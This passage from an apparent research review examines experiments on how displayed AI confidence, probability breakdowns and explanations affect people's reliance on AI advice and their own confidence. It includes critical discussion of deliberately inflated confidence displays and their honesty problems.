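With α at 1 and β at 0, the displayed confidence is unchanged. With both at 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and no figure falls below 73%. The best distortion had a large β, so even low-confidence advice was shown with fairly high confidence. It never changed the recommended answer or the order of the confidence figures, so separation stayed the same.

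In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, the inflated confidence raised accuracy more than the original confidence did on nearly every task. Among British participants, the extra gain was 8.5 points for dating paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The accuracy figures from the first round of data collection suggest why inflation worked:

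| Task | People alone | People with original advice | Advice alone | Lost by not copying the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 14.6 points |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 10.4 points |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 2.0 points |
| A person's income level | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 4.5 points |

The advice was better than the participants' own judgements on every task, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more would have helped. The inflated numbers helped most on the two tasks where people had lost most by not copying the advice. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI was only about five points more accurate than the participants, so there was less to gain from extra persuasion and more to lose. The two studies are therefore compatible. Overconfident numbers can help people who rely too little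 on a much better model, but they cause people to rely too much on a model that is about as good as they are.

### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

A gentler version of the same idea starts from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used its standard formula for the weight that people give to a probability p:

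w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, an estimate from American survey data, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The researchers reversed the formula to choose what to display, so a 79% chance of rain should be shown as about 90%. The corrected numbers are more extreme than the calibrated ones, so the method first calibrates the model and then deliberately makes it overconfident.

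In one task, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, before and after seeing the model's probability of repayment. Different groups saw uncalibrated, calibrated or corrected probabilities, and everyone learned the outcome each time.

Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but it barely changed how closely people's ratings tracked the model's predictions. Adding the correction to the calibrated probabilities significantly raised the correlation between ratings and predictions on both tasks. The groups reported about the same trust in the model.

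The correlation between forecasts and ratings doesn't show whether people made better decisions. If every forecast is ten points too high and everyone becomes more willing to cancel as a result, the correlation can stay the same. Calibration might therefore have improved people's choices without changing the correlation. More extreme forecasts can also raise the correlation just by being more spread out.

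Nizri and colleagues included a group that saw similar corrected probabilities with random outcomes, and its correlation was lower. But people would learn to ignore forecasts followed by random outcomes, so that comparison can't rule out an effect of the wider spread.

### Honesty and its practical side

The obvious objection to both methods is that they show people numbers the designer knows to be wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and say that their methods are not suitable for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues worry about decisions a person is accountable for, such as a diagnosis, because inflated confidence could lead a doctor to follow a mistaken suggestion without enough thought. Li and colleagues add that whoever sets the numbers may have interests of their own. A lender, for example, could raise the displayed confidence to sell people loans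 they shouldn't take rather than to improve their decisions.

Showing 90% could be defended as more honest if people hear it as 79% and so get the right impression, but only if everyone hears it the same way. Nizri and colleagues used one value of γ for all participants, so anyone who reads percentages literally would be misinformed. A user who multiplies the displayed probability by the loss from a mistake would also get the wrong answer.

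Distortion may also stop working as people gain experience. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback and assumed their behaviour would stay the same. But participants in *Learning to Trust* discounted overconfident numbers within 50 trials. People who discover that a system exaggerates may also start to doubt its predictions, as participants did in Li and colleagues' second experiment. When a model is much better than its users, telling them so is an honest way to increase reliance. However, Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants already knew the advice was right about 80% of the time and still followed it too little.

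### From one confidence value to a breakdown

Every experiment in this section showed a single confidence value. Vodrahalli and colleagues' questions and the rain and loan tasks had only two possible answers, so that value gave the full breakdown. The city photographs had three possible answers, the 2025 dot experiment had four and the puzzles had five, so those displays didn't show how the remaining probability was split among the other answers.

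A wrong top probability probably has similar effects when the display also lists other labels, because people still see that number and tend to switch to the label beside it. The studies can't show whether listing the other labels weakens or strengthens those effects. Users might notice their own answer in second place and hesitate to switch, or they might see it at 16% instead of 29% and give it up more readily.

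The experiments that showed people misleading breakdowns can't isolate the effect of wrong probabilities, because they changed other things too. The falsified skin diagnoses had a wrong top label as well as a wrong number, and the worst classifier in the sixteen-label experiment was inaccurate and probably also badly calibrated. A direct test would keep the labels and their order the same and show one group 64%, 29% and 7%, another 83%, 16% and 1%, and a third 50%, 33% and 17%. In theory, people with no opinion of their own should pick the top label in all three groups. The wrong numbers should change answers only among people who already favour a lower-ranked label over a higher-ranked one.

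## Probabilities compared with explanations in reasoning problems

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. Two of them compared showing people only an AI's answer with adding either a probability for every option or an explanation. One used visual puzzles, in which people picked the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes from eight options. The other used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with four options each. Twenty participants saw each display, and each participant answered ten items, six of which the AI got right.

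| What people saw | Correct, visual puzzles | Correct, logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | – |
| Answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | – |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | – | 55.5% |
| AI alone | 60.0% | 60.0% |

### Visual puzzles

On the puzzles, every form of AI help more than doubled accuracy, and the forms differed little. People who saw probabilities gave 14 more correct answers out of 200 than people who saw only the AI's answer. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% interval for that seven-point difference is about −3 to 17 points. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy than explanations, but the pairwise accuracy tests they report do not show that any of these displays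 improved accuracy more than another.

The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each form of help. The probability group saw answers from the network DCNet, the explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the answer-only group saw a mix of the two. The fairest comparison for the probability group is therefore with the heatmap group, which also saw DCNet's answers, with shading on the parts of the picture that most affected its output. These two groups differed by 5.5 points, which could also be due to chance.

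The groups differed most in how often they recovered from the AI's errors. People shown probabilities found the right panel in 30 of the 80 cases where the AI was wrong (37.5%), compared with 13 of 80 (16.2%) for people shown explanations. People shown probabilities also agreed with fewer of the AI's correct answers (75.8% against 84.2%). Cohen and colleagues conclude that fluent explanations hide errors. They may be right, but each group saw only four different wrong answers, and Claude's may have been harder to spot than DCNet's.

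Their smaller experiment doesn't support the idea that explanations hide errors. Twenty-seven people solved puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then fell to 48.8% with the explanation or heatmap. The researchers looked separately at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation or heatmap. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. However, participants had already answered twice before they saw the explanation, so it was less likely to change their answers than one shown with the AI's answer.

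### Accepting the answer when the lead is large

Cohen and colleagues also applied a simple rule retrospectively to the choices of the 20 people in the probability group. The rule accepted DCNet's top answer if that answer led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's choice. It would have produced 69.5% correct answers, nine points more than the participants had scored.

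The published percentages show where the nine points came from:

| | AI right (120 answers) | AI wrong (80 answers) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own answers | 91 correct | 30 correct | 121 (60.5%) |
| After applying the rule | 114 correct | 25 correct | 139 (69.5%) |

People had rejected a correct answer from the AI 29 times, and the rule reversed 23 of those rejections. It also reversed five of their 30 successful corrections, so DCNet must have had a lead of more than 10 points on at least one puzzle it got wrong.

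Anyone looking at the breakdown could have applied this rule by eye. The probabilities therefore contained more useful information than participants used, at least for these ten puzzles.

The 69.5% is still a calculation, because nobody used a system that settled some puzzles automatically and passed on the rest. People who received only the doubtful puzzles might try harder, or might take the handover as a sign that the AI's suggestion was worthless. Each puzzle also accounts for a tenth of the score, so a small change in the lead on one puzzle could move the result by several points. The researchers fixed the 10-point threshold before they looked at participants' performance, so they could not have chosen it to improve the result. But they deliberately picked hard puzzles. DCNet is right on 87.9% of the standard test puzzles, so with that mix the rule would have fewer errors to leave to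 people.

The significance test for the rule also has a fault. Cohen and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. Their effect size is consistent with 120 scores, but only 100 people took part. They seem to have counted the probability group twice, once with its own answers and once with the rule's, as if these came from different people.

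### Logic questions

The logic experiment is cleaner, because it used one set of ten questions and one model, ChatGPT-5. Here is how the four groups reached their scores:

| What people saw | Agreed when AI right (of 120) | Recovered when AI wrong (of 80) | Correct (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75 (62.5%) | 22 (27.5%) | 97 |
| Answer and probabilities | 66 (55.0%) | 28 (35.0%) | 94 |
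| Answer and expert's explanation | 82 (68.3%) | 29 (36.2%) | 111 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 107 (89.2%) | 38 (47.5%) | 145 |

People shown probabilities agreed with the model less often when it was right, which lost nine correct answers, and recovered from its errors more often, which gained six, for a net loss of three. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that probabilities made people more sceptical.

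The explanations from ChatGPT-5 had a much larger effect. People who saw them were the only group to do better than the AI alone, and they beat each of the other three groups (p < 0.001). They gave 48 more correct answers than the answer-only group. Of these, 32 came from accepting the AI's correct answers, which persuasion alone could also achieve. The other 16 came from rejecting its wrong answers and choosing the right one, which persuasion would have made rarer. The explanations must therefore have contained useful information, though only four questions tested whether people could recover from an AI error.

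The published test of error recovery is not reliable. Cohen and colleagues report the same result for recovery as for accuracy in both the logic experiment (H = 22.30) and the puzzle experiment (H = 50.55). Two different measures would rarely produce identical values, so one of each pair is probably a copying mistake. The puzzle value almost certainly belongs to accuracy, because the test covered six groups, including people who saw no AI and so had no AI errors to recover from. The logic value likely belongs to accuracy too.

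The comparison also put probabilities at a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT-5's token probabilities, so they prompted it for a confidence rating for each option. The rating for its chosen answer was often very high whether or not the answer was right, so the breakdown gave users little help in deciding which answers to doubt. DCNet's probabilities were more spread out and matched its accuracy more closely, which may be why probabilities looked better on the puzzles. The experiments therefore compared good explanations with poor probabilities on one task, and possibly poor explanations with good probabilities on the other.

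### Why reasons might help where percentages don't

Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the form of the task. Logic questions are in words, so a written explanation suits them, while someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate sentences back into shapes. This is plausible, but experts' explanations were also in words, and they raised accuracy on the logic questions by only seven points over the answer alone.

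Another possible reason is that the researchers prompted the two language models differently. For the puzzles, they asked Claude to pick the best option and give three or four lines of logic for it. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each option related to the argument. They showed participants the output unedited. Participants therefore apparently read a comment on each runner-up in the logic questions, much as a breakdown gives each runner-up a number, but read a case for only one answer in the puzzles.

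Readers can also check an explanation against the passage. Suppose the argument in a passage is that a shop must be registered because it displays a licence and every registered shop displays one. The question asks for the flaw, and the AI wrongly picks "the sample is too small". If the AI explains that the argument generalises from a few cases, a reader can look for those cases in the passage and find none. If it gives only a probability of 92%, the reader has nothing in the passage to compare the number with and can only decide how far to trust the model.

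Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations using questions about little-known facts. They asked 308 people yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them a supposed language model's answers, half of which were right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to make the answers impossible for participants to check by using problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They showed high-school graduates an AI's solutions, half of which were right, and asked them to judge whether each was correct, with 25 people per display.

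| Task and display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Facts: explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Facts: links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Facts: explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Exam: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam: reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Exam: the model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Exam: summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
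| Exam: reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Reasons in favour of the answer made people accept more right answers and somewhat more wrong ones in both studies. On the factual questions, people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Links to sources worked better, even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time. When people opened a link, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% when they didn't. The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may open more of them.

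Three of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study came with explanations that contradicted them. The answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison depends on only three questions, but *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people agreed less with inconsistent answers. People can evidently check the explanations, but a 70% agreement rate means that most either didn't check or ignored the result.

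Palod and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that only reasons for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The summary of the model's working also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did. The lower acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided reasons, 46.9% compared with 54.2%, is a difference of about seven judgements out of a hundred and could be due to chance. People judged the AI correctly 54% of the time with the bare answer and at most 60% with any explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. That small gain fits the idea that reasons help mainly when people can check them, although the exam problems differed from the law school questions in other ways.

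### Explanations that only persuade

In many decisions, users have no argument they can check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people judged whether someone had a high income or would pass a course, with predictions from GPT-4o to help them. Explanations made people follow the model more often but did not significantly change their accuracy (p = 0.44). In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. For example, an explanation might say that a student will pass because they study regularly and have few absences. A participant can confirm both facts in the table, but can't confirm that they outweigh the student's other circumstances.

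A study of student drop-out by Spillner and colleagues showed some participants bar charts of how much each fact about a student, such as grades or unpaid fees, had pushed the AI towards predicting "graduate" or "drop out". These charts explained the prediction rather than showing the probability of each outcome, so the study belongs with the others on explanations.

When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation (interval about 1.2 to 21), and 6.5 times as high with the same information in a written paragraph (2.0 to 22). These estimates are very imprecise. The researchers collected the chart and text data in a second round, after replacing the AI, so some of the difference may come from the new AI's suggestions. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 77% of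 disagreements when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them judge whether the AI was right.

Many participants may not have taken in the explanations at all. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of people missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, so people had little reason to read the explanation closely. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of improving people's reliance on a language model. Their 400 participants answered law school logic questions and estimated quantities from images. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

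### Several answers instead of one

Language models can give different answers when asked the same question again, so a designer can also show uncertainty by displaying several answers. Two votes for one answer and one for another amount to a rough breakdown, with reasons attached to each label. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving a first answer, participants read one, two or three passages, each of which argued for either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the passages' majority answer:

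| Passages | Switched to a correct majority answer | Switched to a wrong majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| All in agreement | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Nearly everyone gave up their first answer when the passages agreed. A dissenting passage made people more likely to keep it, and the effect was about the same whether that answer was right or wrong. The right-hand column has so few people that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

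An equal drop in both kinds of switching can still be useful in practice. Lee and colleagues assembled the combinations of passages themselves, so a split vote did not indicate whether the majority was right. If a real model contradicts itself mainly on questions it gets wrong, split votes will appear mostly where caution is useful, but if it repeats the same mistake every time, three matching passages will mislead people as much as one would.

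Participants also answered questions about the passages' content. After adjusting for how many passages were correct and which came first, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement between passages improved scores among people who read two, but had no significant effect among those who read three. Without the adjustment, people who saw consistent and inconsistent passages scored about the same. The passages all answered the same question, so the best number to show could well differ for other questions.

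People responded to the disagreement between passages in different ways. Some read more carefully, some chose the passage that seemed more logical or matched what they already believed, and one was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), users also compared several responses to see whether they agreed, although one participant took disagreement as a sign that the system knew more. Someone who only counts how many passages support each answer could get the same information from "Germany 67%, United Kingdom 33%" without reading all three, so the passages have an advantage only for users who weigh the arguments in them.

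## Effects on the user's own confidence and trust

A display may affect how sure people feel, or what they think of the system, without changing their answers. Researchers measure these effects in several ways, and a change in one measure does not imply a change in another.

Researchers usually ask people to rate their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or as a percentage. A rating given before people see the model's output describes their unaided judgement, while a later one describes an answer that the model may have helped to produce. Researchers measure trust in the system with questionnaires, often once at the end of a session.

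Researchers measure how well confidence tracks accuracy by comparing people's confidence ratings with how often their answers are right. Someone who is right 64% of the time but 72% confident on average is overconfident by eight percentage points. Marusich and colleagues found that seeing a probability brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy in tasks with two possible labels.

### Less confidence with the same performance

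*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that showing uncertainty made hospital staff less sure of their decisions. The 16 participants, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, used a prototype that forecast patients' care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a line. The second added a shaded band of plausible values, which was wider on more uncertain days. The third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

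Participants used all three versions and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after each. They also answered questions about the charts, scored from 0 to 1:

| Version | Confidence | Finding days that needed action | Finding days with the least uncertain care forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5.00 | 0.96 | – |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Line, band and past forecasts | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

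Only the drop from the first version to the second was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The version with past forecasts always came last, so practice may explain part of the recovery.

Confidence was unrelated to performance, but the study measured performance only by whether planners read the charts correctly. It did not check whether the wards ended up with enough nurses. A planner can read a forecast correctly and still be wrong about what will happen on a given day, so some loss of confidence may have been justified.

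Confusion is another possible cause. When asked for the most uncertain day, participants often picked the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. A short note on how to read the band didn't solve this.

The study covers forecasts of quantities rather than labels. A list such as "melanoma 60%, mole 30%" has no band to misread, so it might not reduce confidence in the same way. Participants' scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between versions, but with 16 people the study could have missed a moderate change.

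### Confidence that moves towards the model's

A model's stated confidence may also influence how sure people are of answers they reach alone. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), who also ran the experiment with city photographs, asked 270 people to judge whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The AI was right in 80% of its cases and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so its confidence was accurate on average. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

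For each block of cases, the researchers calculated

confidence gap = |person's average confidence − 80.4%|

The gap shrank when people worked with the AI (d = 0.42), and when they worked alone again it was still smaller than at the start (d = 0.30). In the middle block, people rated their own answer to each case before they saw the AI's, so they can't have copied its confidence on that case and must have been influenced by what they had seen on earlier ones.

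This influence can make a person's calibration worse even when the model is well calibrated. Suppose someone who is right 64% of the time raises their average confidence from 72% to 76%. They move closer to the AI's 80%, but are now overconfident by 12 points instead of 8. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 participants were, like this person, overconfident but less confident than the AI. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level would have reduced their overconfidence.

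Among the 90 people who could use the AI's advice to revise their answers, those with worse calibration more often stayed wrong when the AI was right (r = 0.34). They were also less likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one (r = −0.23). Both results are consistent with overconfident people ignoring advice, but the correlations don't establish that overconfidence was the cause.

The experiment lacked two important comparison groups, one that saw the AI's answers without its confidence and one that did all 120 cases without an AI. People may have grown surer with practice. Since 245 of them were less confident than the AI in the middle block, a general rise in confidence would have looked like alignment with the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began surer than the AI became less confident, but people with unusually high ratings in one block tend to give less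 extreme ratings in the next anyway. Giving different groups AIs with different average confidence would be a better test.

Feedback on correct answers weakened the effect. People who received it showed no significant lasting change when they worked alone again.

After advice, people's confidence in their final answer was even closer to the AI's, with an average gap of 3.0 points compared with 7.9 for first answers. The confidence of someone who adopts an AI's answer purely on its authority should roughly match the AI's. But in 69% of cases the person already agreed with the AI, and that agreement is extra evidence. By the combination formula, a person at 70% confidence who agrees with an AI at 80% should be 90% sure if their errors are independent. The figure here would be lower because the person and the AI relied on much of the same information.

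In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, whichever explanation they saw.

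The percentage may not have raised participants' confidence. The AI based its certainty on the claim and documents, and conflicting documents could lower it. Participants could read the same documents, so clear evidence might have raised both their confidence and the AI's. Everyone also saw a percentage, so there was no group without one for comparison. A study could separate the two explanations by showing different percentages beside the same claim.

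### More extreme judgements without more confidence

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested a pie chart that looks like a two-label breakdown but means something else. They trained simple classifiers to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and picked words whose effect on the classifier would surprise people. For instance, "problems" counted as evidence for a positive review because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems".

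The chart showed the percentages of training reviews containing a given word that were positive and negative. If 70% of the reviews containing "problems" were positive, the chart would show 70% positive even for an angry review that uses the word to complain. A classifier's breakdown for that review would also depend on its other words, and might give "negative" a 95% probability.

The 300 participants each judged four words by moving a slider from "very negative" to "very positive". Those without help chose the correct side about half the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw only the chart were right significantly more often and took no longer. People who had the chart were also more likely to push the slider all the way to one end. Reviews or typical phrases alone made such extreme judgements rarer.

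The chart did not make people significantly more confident, and they did not find it more helpful or trust the system more. One reason for the confidence result may be that Qu and colleagues asked for a single rating covering both the slider judgement and a list of situations in which someone might use the word that way. People who saw only the chart had trouble listing valid situations, so they could have been sure of the direction but unsure of the reason.

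The extreme slider positions may be reasonable. The slider measured how positive or negative a word seemed, and a chart that is nearly all one colour is a good reason to move the slider to the end. The result would be more worrying if people did the same for a single review.

When the chart came with example reviews or typical phrases, trust and perceived helpfulness rose, but confidence still did not.

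### Whether admitting uncertainty costs an adviser credibility

A designer might leave out probabilities for fear that "wolf, 55%" makes the system look incompetent, and there is some support for this fear. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that experts who admit ignorance can expect to be replaced by more confident ones. Earlier experimenters described a "confidence heuristic", in which people assume that an adviser who sounds surer knows more.

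Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argued that such findings confuse the adviser's manner with the content of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, such as baseball games. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how the researchers varied the two separately. Some advisers began with "I am not sure", while others went straight to the prediction. The prediction was either certain (the Cubs will win) or uncertain (the Cubs have a 57% chance of winning). Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

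People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were unsure, but they rated advisers who gave probabilities or ranges at least as highly as those who expressed no uncertainty. When choosing between two advisers, most people preferred the one who gave probabilities or ranges. However, people disliked hearing the word "probably" from an otherwise confident adviser.

The argument that moderate confidence can signal expertise applies better to predicting a baseball game than to labelling a photograph of a wolf. Everybody knows that the result of a game is uncertain, but the photograph already has a correct label, and users may expect a competent system to identify it. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but this tendency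 made no difference when the situation was highly certain.

People in the 2018 studies also viewed probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favourably than ones near 50%, which the researchers attribute to higher figures being more informative. This could mislead users of a breakdown with many labels, because a top label with 40% may look worse than a coin toss even when it is well ahead of six others with 10% each.

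Ratings of an adviser also don't show whether people take the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people followed advice in 12 later studies with 17,615 participants. Participants predicted quantities, such as the total points in a football game, then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a person. In most of these studies, half the forecasts came with a range and the chance that the result would fall inside it. The best guess was the same with or without the range.

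In the ten sports studies, people chose the adviser's forecast over their own about three percentage points more often when it included a range. Nine of the ten studies showed a difference in this direction, and it was significant in five. Only one of all 12 studies showed the opposite. The effect is small, but it was measured in far more people than took part in the rent experiment, whose result was in the same direction.

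Greater credibility isn't always a benefit, because the range had a similar effect whether the advice was good or random. Most of the forecasts were better than participants' own, so following them more often was sensible, but people who received random advice would have done better to ignore it. These studies used quantities with a range around them, and none compared showing a label alone with showing probabilities for several labels.

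### What people do with the uncertainty

In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied how people without special training reason about a model's uncertainty. Seventeen participants estimated house prices with an interactive chart, with a model's predictions, and with the same predictions plus their uncertainty. According to Rollwagen and colleagues' summary, seeing the uncertainty led people to reason more deliberately, which reduced their over-reliance on the model.

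The study had 17 participants and its evidence is qualitative, so it gives a plausible account of what uncertainty can do but can't establish how often that happens. It also conflicts with the larger experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which people who saw a probability took no longer to answer. A possible reason is that people in that experiment chose between two labels, which may take less thought than estimating a price.

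The hospital staff had more trouble acting on the uncertainty. One asked what they were supposed to do with it. Another thought it was of little use to an experienced planner, but said they would schedule extra staff when absences were hard to predict. Nine of the 16 wanted further explanation, such as why some days were harder to predict than others. Users who see a percentage beside a label are left with the same questions unless they can order another test, ask a colleague or postpone the decision.

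### Whether trust predicts reliance

People's stated trust in a display is a poor predictor of which display they will rely on. The pie chart changed people's judgements without changing their trust, as did the exaggerated probabilities in the rain and loan experiments. Willingness to pay was no better a predictor, since people valued three ImageNet displays about equally even though the displays did not work equally well.

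Interview comments can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In another part of the hospital study, participants considered six suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without explanations. Several said that explanations increased their trust or made them more willing to act, but on average participants accepted a similar number of suggestions with explanations (4.50) and without (4.44). Their confidence in their own decisions was more closely related to their behaviour, with more confident participants accepting fewer suggestions (p = 0.02).

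Differences in trust between people may still matter. Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Where people looked for information is a different measure from how often they accepted the AI's verdict.

A trust score given once at the end of a session does not vary from case to case, so even a strong link between trust and overall agreement would not show whether people follow the model in the right cases.
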